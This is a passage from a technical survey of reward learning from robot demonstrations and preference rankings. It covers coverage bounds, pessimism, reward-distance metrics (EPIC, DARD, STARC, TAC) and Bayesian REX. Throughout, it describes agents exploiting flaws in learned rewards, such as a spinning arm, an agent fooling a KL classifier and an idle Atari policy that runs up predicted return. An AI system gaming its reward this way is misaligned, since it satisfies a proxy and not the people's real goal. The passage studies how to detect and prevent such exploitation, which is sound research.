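How much the average error matters depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the recordings represent the behaviour that the agent might adopt. Let μ(a) be the share of recordings that show behaviour a, and π(a) the probability that a policy produces it. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest value of π(a)/μ(a). If the average error is ε and the policy π̂ maximises the learned reward, then

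regret ≤ (C(π\*) + C(π̂)) ε,

where π\* is the best policy. The learned reward can underrate the best policy by at most C(π\*)ε and overrate the agent's by at most C(π̂)ε, and these two mistakes together limit the regret.

In the example, C(π\*) is 2 and C(π̂) is 1,000, so the bound is about 2 and guarantees nothing. If a quarter of the recordings had shown hammering and the average error were still 0.002, the bound for an agent that hammers would be 0.012. Hammering has a regret of 1, which is above that bound, so the agent couldn't have preferred it.

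*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage argument of this kind to turn prediction error into a bound on regret. It also analyses when it helps to learn from differences between two attempts in the same situation instead of from individual scores. If bright lighting raises the scores of every attempt in a room, subtracting one score from another removes its effect. This can prevent a bias that more data would not remove, though for linear rewards it can also make the estimate noisier. Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of spurious features that differ between the two attempts, such as the speed of the arm.

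A theorem in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, shows that more comparisons may not close the gap. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. After n comparisons, the usual loss gives weights θ̂ that satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

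‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ K √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where θ\* are the true weights and K is a constant. The error goes to zero as n grows. Yet Zhu and colleagues also found cases in which an agent that always picks the action with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the value of n.

Both results can be true because the theorem measures distance using Σ, a matrix computed from the feature differences between the compared attempts. An error in the weights therefore counts only to the extent that these comparisons could reveal it. If the better attempt in every compared pair is ahead by as much in closeness as in speed, moving weight from closeness to speed changes neither the predicted preferences nor the distance in the theorem.

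### Pessimism and penalties

An agent can need less coverage if it is pessimistic about unfamiliar behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this for an agent that chooses among a few options. An option with very few samples can look best by luck, even when a good option has plenty of samples. The agent should therefore compare the lower ends of the options' plausible reward ranges instead of their estimated rewards. If touching has an estimated reward of 1 ± 0.1 and hammering 2 ± 3, their lower ends are 0.9 and −1, so the agent touches the target.

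With pessimism, the recordings still need to cover good behaviour well, but no longer every kind of bad behaviour. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under such a condition, the regret of a pessimistic agent shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n). But pessimism also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that is better than any demonstration. The size of the plausible range is also hard to calculate for a neural network, and a range that is too narrow offers little protection.

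Another approach is *regularisation*, which here means penalising the agent for departing from the recorded behaviour. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a penalty during policy training is one way to implement pessimism. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the recordings, the best policy chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to

μ(a) exp(r̂(a)/λ),

where r̂(a) is the learned reward. The table applies this to the hammering example.

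| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Touches the target | Stops short | Hammers | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.2% | 0.62 |

A weak penalty hardly helps, and a strong one keeps the agent close to the recordings, in which the arm touched the target half the time. The best strength depends on the size of the error, which we can't know without the true reward. Behaviour that no recording shows has μ(a) = 0, so this penalty would rule it out, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to outperform its demonstrations.

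Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty in practice, with four strengths from 0.01 to 10. They estimated the divergence with a classifier trained in advance and subtracted the estimate from the learned reward. The penalty didn't help at any strength, and the agents did even worse because they also learned to exploit the classifier. A penalty calculated by a fixed neural network can have the same weakness as the reward it is supposed to protect, though this doesn't show that an exact penalty would fail.

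### Collecting more varied demonstrations

Wider coverage is the most direct remedy, provided the new recordings separate features that used to occur together. In the two-room grid, for example, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents went wrong in the room that the comparisons had hardly covered. It is hard, though, to know what the recordings are missing.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method that examines demonstrations to find what they leave unclear. In their example, a robot arm has to carry a coffee cup upright, close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the demonstrator may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The program compares this variation with the variation expected if the demonstrator were controlling that distance.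 It then names the uncertain feature and requests demonstrations that take it into account.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, the method usually recovered the reward better than asking about random features did. The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a physical arm under three conditions. The extra demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far.

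The gain is small, but the comparison suggests that extra demonstrations without guidance can be useless. The robot always named the correct feature in this study, which it wouldn't always do in practice. The algorithm also gave extra weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations, so the explanation may not account for the whole improvement. The method needs a list of features in advance, so it can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

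### Comparing the agent's own behaviour

New comparisons should expose a spinning arm as soon as an agent starts to spin. In Atari, agents didn't exploit the reward for long while people were still correcting it. Tien and colleagues had less success in a preliminary test. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and updated both the reward and the agent. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly.

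New comparisons can therefore miss the problem even when the judge makes no mistakes. Correcting one exploit may leave others, and a network that starts from a wrong reward may adjust it only slightly. As the relearning tests showed, a reward that works for the current agent may fail to train a new one.

### Removing irrelevant inputs

Designers can remove irrelevant inputs themselves when they know which ones are irrelevant. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave this job to a language model. In their task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and 19 numbers describe the positions and orientations of the objects. When a user asks the robot to stay away from the laptop, GPT-4o marks the numbers that matter. The reward network still receives all 19, but training adds a penalty if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward:

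penalty = Σⱼ |r̂(s with noise added to input j) − r̂(s)|,

where the sum includes only the irrelevant inputs.

A similar method that received the instructions but no marks showing which inputs were relevant needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant inputs worked when the marks were correct but did poorly with GPT-4o's marks, because it also removed inputs wrongly marked as irrelevant. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs that GPT-4o marked as relevant were not, and this rose to nearly half with ambiguous instructions, such as to stay away without saying from what.

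On a physical arm, regret was 45% lower than without the marks, and 59% lower when the marks were correct. The researchers measured regret by using the learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories. They didn't train an agent on the reward, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would find and exploit its flaws. The method also wouldn't prevent the error in Feeding, since the spoon's position is relevant to that task.

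### Choosing which attempts to rank

Most of the tests so far add information to the data. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) instead tried to get more from existing recordings. They built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. Successful agents go to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can also get calm water by standing still anywhere.

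The IMPEC method builds a ranking one attempt at a time. It uses a probability distribution over the reward network's weights to measure uncertainty about the reward. The program picks the attempt whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most, and the judge compares it with a few already ranked attempts to place it in the ranking. If the new attempt beats the fifth-best, it must also beat everything ranked below that, so the program can add those comparisons without asking the judge.

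The table shows average true returns over five runs. IMPEC and the standard method used the same number of answers from the judge. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage for IMPEC at least this large if the methods were equally good.

| Task | Standard comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Reach it past moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
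| Reach it through a gap in lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| The same, with the goal in new places | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The evidence is encouraging but weak, and most of the improvement came from fewer runs learning the wrong goal. In a further test with 25 runs per method, two runs failed with IMPEC and six with the standard method. Six also failed without the ranking, and four failed when attempts were ranked but chosen at random. In the lava task, the standard method needed 1,500 answers to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

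Chen and colleagues kept the judge's error rate fairly low and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place in the ranking, and the program then derives further wrong comparisons from it. T-REX already uses every comparison that its ranking implies, so it would benefit mainly from a better choice of demonstrations. If calm water occurs only at the goal in all the recordings, no ranking of them can separate calm water from the goal.

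### Asking for reasons

When two features always occur together, a judge can show which one matters by explaining their preference. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so comparisons alone couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. The researchers then swapped the colours.

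Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory as a list of numbers φ and uses a language model to turn the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another list ψ. It splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and a remainder, φ − φ∥. In the stricter of its two versions, training makes the first part explain the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both attempts. Colour should then have no influence on which attempt wins.

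The table shows how many pairs the rewards ordered correctly after the colours were swapped, when trained on two tasks together.

| Test | Comparisons only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 60% | 82% |
| Place the larger cube in a bin | 82% | 94% |
| Pick up the larger cube, from camera images | 17% | 71% |

The 17% is far worse than guessing, so that reward must have relied mostly on colour. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on the first test only from 57% to 69% without reasons, but from 73% to 91% with them. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons still led to 78%. When the researchers trained on four tasks, though, the reward for pulling a cube did slightly worse with reasons.

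In a separate set of simulated tasks, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs correlated at 0.92 with the success of agents trained on the rewards. The study compared only a few methods, but this measure is much more promising than ordinary test accuracy was in Tien and colleagues' experiments. A useful test set should therefore include pairs in which a suspicious feature and the real goal disagree, such as a small red cube and a large blue one.

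*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method splits the reward model's internal representation into factors that determine the true reward and factors that don't, such as answer length, and is designed to keep the second group from influencing the score.

The reasons in the cube experiments came from a program and were always correct, while people may give vague or mistaken ones. Even a correct reason can be too imprecise to help. In Feeding, a judge might say that the spoon got closer to the mouth. In every recording where the spoon approaches from the front, this reason fits the signed difference as well as it fits the distance.

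## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

In a simulator, where researchers know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly and express the difference as one number. This is useful because a test set can leave out behaviour that the learned reward scores wrongly, and training an agent on the reward is slow and can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward.

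Subtracting one reward from the other gives a misleading number. Suppose the robot arm's gripper is either away from the target or touching it, and at each step it can stay or switch. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the gripper touching the target. The table compares this reward with three alternatives, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Shaped copy | Negated reward | Reward for staying still |
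|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away → away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Away → touching | 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Touching → away | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching → touching | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average difference from the true reward | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shaped copy adds potential shaping, with a potential of 10 at the target and 0 elsewhere. An arm trained on the copy still moves to the target and stays there. But if we measure distance by subtracting the rewards, the copy is five times as far from the true reward as the negated reward is, even though an arm trained on the negated reward learns to avoid the target.

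Scale can also make the numerical distance between rewards misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it far from the original without changing which behaviour it favours. A very small reward and its negative are almost identical numerically, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

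Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both scale and shaping. It rewrites each reward in a standard form, a step called *canonicalisation*, and then measures how well the two standard forms correlate. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, A and S′ are independent random draws of a state, an action and another state, and E is the average over those draws. The formula starts with the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. It adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant.

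These extra terms cancel the shaping. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to the reward for the transition, but takes 1 off the reward for every transition out of s′, which lowers the next term by γ. Raising the potential of s by 1 takes 1 off both the reward for the transition and the average that the formula subtracts.

In the shaped copy, the two rewards for leaving the "away" state average 5, the two for leaving the "touching" state average −5, and the overall average is 0. The reward for moving from away to touching becomes

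10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

| Canonical reward | True reward | Shaped copy | Negated reward | Reward for staying still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away → away | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Away → touching | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Touching → away | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
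| Touching → touching | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

The shaped copy now has a distance of 0, and the negated reward has the largest possible distance, 1. An unrelated reward has a distance of about 0.71, so 0.6 is a poor result. The true reward in this example depends only on where a step ends, so canonicalisation just subtracts 0.5 from it. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) calculates the distance directly from the correlation.

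The sample of transitions comes from what Gleave and colleagues call the *coverage distribution*. If a state appears neither in this sample nor in the random draws, its reward has no effect on the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend that the distribution cover plausible transitions broadly, for example by mixing random actions with those of an expert.

They also proved that a small distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

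regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward. K is large if the best policy for either reward often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics, provided the sample covers the transitions the agents make.

However, the guarantee is very loose. If the sample contains the gripper's four transitions equally often, K is 4, ‖R‖₂ is 0.71, and the bound is about 450 times the distance. The arm can never lose more than 10, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.02.

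### Whether EPIC predicts how well an agent will do

The main test used PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent goes around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards and measured their distances from the true reward using three coverage distributions. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

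| Reward | Distance: random actions | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return: original maze | Return: changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
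| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, which were learned adversarially. The policies trained alongside the bad rewards looked fine, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. EPIC revealed the same problem as a relearning test, but without training a new agent. The evidence is limited, because four rewards in two well-separated groups show little about how EPIC ranks rewards of similar quality. In the changed maze, the preference reward led to a better return than the regression reward, even though its EPIC distance from the true reward was larger.

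Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the test fail. It equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. With either sample alone, EPIC therefore rated Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward, and only the mixture of the two exposed the problem.

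"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares EPIC with two simpler measures. Episode return correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes, much like the plots of predicted against true returns in the T-REX experiments. In PointMass, where an agent moves along a line, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards because episodes started in different places, so shaping changed their returns by different amounts. NPEC searches for the closest scaled and shaped version of a reward. It gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.58 because the search was inaccurate, and it took over eight hours for 25 comparisons. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training agents for the same comparisons took about four hours.

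Newer results are mixed. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), vision-language reward models with lower EPIC distances also trained better agents. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship between EPIC distance and agents' performance when language models wrote reward functions and revised them after seeing the trained agents. The correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and the rank of the agents' scores was −0.08 across ten Meta-World tasks and +0.08 across four MuJoCo tasks. EPIC still distinguished most methods' rewards from random ones on Meta-World, where their distances were about 0.2 and 0.65 respectively.

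One likely reason is that the 1,024 sampled transitions came only from competent policies, so they provide little information about how a reward affects a policy early in training. A reward can also be close to the true one but hard to learn from. EPIC therefore seems more useful for rejecting bad rewards than for choosing among reasonable ones.

### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so computing it requires rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This is deliberate, since a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a reward network isn't trained on such transitions, so its output for them can be arbitrary.

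Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, introduced DARD to avoid most of these transitions. It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonical form to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where a model of the environment predicts S′ as the result of action A in state s, and S″ as the result of A in s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are usually close together.

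The table shows agents' returns for Reacher and distances computed on transitions from random actions. Wulfe and colleagues built the "noisy" reward as a check, using a shaped copy of the true reward for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD with the simulator | DARD with a learned model | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
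| Noisy reward | 0.529 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, although the agent trained on the preference reward did far worse. DARD rated the regression reward as closer. In a game of avoiding bouncing balls, the regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC, about what an unrelated reward would get, and 0.03 under DARD. The agent trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the true reward.

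DARD distances still need careful interpretation. In Reacher, the two learned rewards' distances from the true reward differ by only 0.014, which is too small to reflect the gap in returns. The good regression reward had a distance of 0.184 when measured on expert transitions, well above the bad preference reward's distance when measured on transitions from random actions. A distance is therefore meaningful only relative to others measured on the same sample.

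The method also needs an accurate model of the environment and assumes that the dynamics stay the same. It works poorly when all nearby transitions earn similar rewards, as when a robot moves a tiny distance per step and the reward is its distance from the goal. Errors in the reward network can then be much larger than the differences between those rewards.

### STARC: bounding the regret from both sides

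Skalse and colleagues define STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures with a stronger guarantee. Each measure canonicalises both rewards, divides each by its size, and computes the distance between the results.

The canonicalisation removes shaping and one other harmless difference. For example, replacing the two outcomes of the earlier gamble, 11 and −10, with 0.5 each leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. EPIC and DARD treat the two versions as different, while STARC treats them as the same. One canonical form that does this is called VAL:

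C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is the state that follows action a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the gripper example, VAL with random actions gives the same four numbers as EPIC.

The guarantee concerns an agent that moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Take the largest true return it could lose this way, and divide by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that

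L·d ≤ worst relative regret ≤ U·d,

where d is the STARC distance and the positive constants L and U don't depend on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the reward rather than on how much the agent can lose. In the gripper example, using the shaped copy as the true reward makes EPIC's bound ten times weaker, although the amount the arm can lose stays the same. EPIC can also give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, so a large distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

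Skalse and colleagues constructed a counterexample to DARD in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle, whichever of two actions the agent takes. It compares two rewards that are both 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, one reward is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. An agent would always receive the same reward under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive if the sample used to compute it includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues took their samples from actual attempts, in which both rewards would always be 0, so the example is a better objection to DARD's theory than to its experiments.

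Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. Each measure's correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. A different way of measuring size and distance raised the last figure to 0.873.

In larger environments, a neural network has to estimate V. On Reacher, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a STARC distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90, probably because estimation errors add up in the calculation instead of canceling. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order was correct, but the theorem is of little use if the estimated distance is this far off.

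Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V requires much of the computation that a direct comparison is meant to avoid. Their main concern is small samples. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. EPIC then averages over a small, unrepresentative set of transitions, and the shaping no longer cancels. Their measure, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form to correct for this, and it was better at recognising rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour.

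A measure can also be too strict. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a range of measures. The weakest checks only whether the best action under the estimated reward does well under the true one, which is enough if that action will always be available. STARC is safer when the best action might be unavailable, but it may reject a reward that would have trained the agent well.

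### Replacing the true reward with a person's ranking

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require the true reward. Researchers can use them to find which learning method works best on a benchmark, but when a reward is being learned because no one has a formula for it, these metrics can't check the result directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. This could catch an error that only one method makes, but rewards trained on the same misleading recordings may well share the same mistake.

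Even a benchmark's reward may not match what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped backwards did about as well. A learned reward could match such a benchmark's reward exactly and still have the same loophole.

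The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) replaces the true reward with a person's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have a person rank a set of trajectories, rank the same trajectories by their returns under the reward being tested, and calculate

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Shaping can't change it if the attempts have the same distribution of starting states and continue indefinitely.

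In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking of these four options matches most people's on five of the six pairs, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

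Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories from a small grid game about eating and drinking, presented as a domain expert's, and then picked the better of two reward functions. Without TAC, 65% of their choices were the reward function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% with TAC and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without TAC to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with the chart as well. The ranking came from the game's performance measure, which the researchers also used to judge the agents, so the study shows that TAC helps when the ranking is perfect.

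*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen TAC scores, and in 20% when they had seen only the returns. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

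People still changed the weights 44 times on average with TAC, so the same paper introduces a way to train on it directly. Soft-TAC replaces the abrupt switch between agreement and disagreement with a smooth curve. Its loss is

1 − average of y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two predicted returns, y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets the steepness of the curve. No single pair can add more than 2 to this loss before averaging, whereas the T-REX loss has no upper limit, so one badly mislabelled pair does less damage. Rewards trained with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than those trained with the usual loss on three simulated tasks. But once a reward has trained on a set of comparisons, a high TAC on that set is no longer independent evidence.

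### What the chosen trajectories leave out

Without ties, TAC is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1, so it is ranking accuracy on a different scale. The Reacher reward that taught an arm to spin had an accuracy of 96.6%, which corresponds to a TAC of 0.93. Like any measure computed on a test set, TAC misses errors that the test trajectories don't reveal. The misleading reward in the simplified Feeding example would score a perfect 1 on trajectories that all stay in front of the mouth.

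Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that trajectories from one region may not reveal errors elsewhere, and suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid game, scores from 12 such trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. More complex tasks may need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that TAC predicted which racing agents a judge would prefer only once the set of comparisons was large enough. That experiment used 400 comparisons, but the design runs collected only ten per round for at most four rounds.

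Even a large set of trajectories can cover too narrow a range of behavior. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, calculated TAC from 500 trajectories recorded while an agent trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward gives an agent no incentive to exploit flaws in the learned reward, so these trajectories may never reveal them.

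Adding attempts by an agent trained on the learned reward would help, but it requires the training that these measures are supposed to avoid. Even then, the average can hide the problem. If a learned reward orders 12 demonstrations perfectly but puts the new agent's attempt at the top when it belongs at the bottom, 12 of the 78 pairs are wrong and TAC falls from 1 to 0.69. With 500 correctly ordered trajectories instead of 12, the same mistake leaves TAC at 0.992. Comparing the agent's attempt separately with the best demonstration is therefore still worthwhile.

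## Using uncertainty about the reward to catch exploitation

T-REX fits one reward to a ranking, although many others fit it equally well. If all of them give a new policy a high return, it doesn't matter much which one is right. If some give it a very low return, we can't tell from the ranking whether the policy is good. We may therefore be able to detect an agent that exploits a flaw in one reward by calculating its return under many. This check doesn't require the true reward, and it works on a single policy.

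*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method called Bayesian REX.

### Sampling rewards that fit a ranking

Bayesian REX starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards before anyone has ranked anything. It then weights each reward by how probable that reward makes the ranking. The result is the *posterior*,

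P(w | ranking) ∝ P(w) × Π exp(βw·Fⱼ) / (exp(βw·Fᵢ) + exp(βw·Fⱼ)).

As before, w is a list of weights and F is a trajectory's list of feature totals. The product covers every pair in which trajectory j is ranked above trajectory i, and each factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct order. The number β represents how reliable the comparisons are, and Brown and colleagues set it to 1.

Older Bayesian methods for IRL ask how probable the demonstrator's actions are under each candidate reward. To answer that, they have to work out the best behaviour for every candidate, which for an Atari game means more than ten hours of training per reward. The ranking formula needs only the predicted returns of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues made it cheap to calculate in four steps:

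1. They pre-train a network that turns a stack of four frames into 64 features. It learns from the T-REX loss and from four tasks that need no labels: predicting the action between two states, predicting the next state, estimating how far apart in time two frames are, and reconstructing the image.
2. They freeze everything except the last layer, so the reward is w·φ(s) and only the 64 weights remain uncertain.
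3. They add up the features along each of the 12 demonstrations and store the totals.
4. They start from random weights and repeatedly propose a small random change, rescaling the weights to length 1. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, the program moves to them. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

The fourth step is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which, if run for long enough, draws samples from each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Because the totals are stored, predicting the returns for one proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. An unfrozen network would have to process every frame of every demonstration again. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics processor.

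Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, so a reward that is linear in frozen features can still be useful. In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX learned about as much from 20 ranked random attempts as the older method did from 20 optimal demonstrations. It did far worse with only two ranked attempts, because they provide a single comparison.

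### From many rewards to a lower bound

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues run it 100 times and average the feature totals. They then multiply these averages by each sampled set of weights to get a predicted return under each reward, without running the policy again. The 5th percentile of these predictions is the *lower bound*, so the predicted return is at least that high under 95% of the sampled rewards. In finance, the same quantity is called value at risk.

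Suppose that the better attempts with the robot arm touched the target for longer and also lasted longer. The ranking then leaves open whether the passing of time is good or bad in itself. All three of these rewards could fit it:

| Weight on seconds touching | Weight on seconds elapsed | Arm touches for 8 of 12 seconds | Arm does nothing for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 80 |
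| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 60 |
| 0.96 | −0.28 | 4.3 | −28 |
| Average | | 10.8 | 37.3 |

The average prediction is higher for the idle arm than for the arm that does the task, but the lowest prediction is −28 for the idle arm and 4.3 for the other. The reward functions assign different values to each second, which changes the total little over 12 seconds but a lot over 100.

### Agents that do nothing

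Brown and colleagues tested this on Atari with a policy that never acts. In Beam Rider, it survived 99,994 steps, until the program running the game timed out. They compared this policy with four others, A to D, saved at successive stages while a PPO agent trained on the game score.

| Beam Rider policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
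| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy has the highest average prediction of the five. It earns only about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D, but it lasts 34 times as long. That length also explains its very low bound, which is only −0.016 per step. The sampled rewards therefore differed only slightly on each idle step, but the differences added up over 100,000 steps and became obvious.

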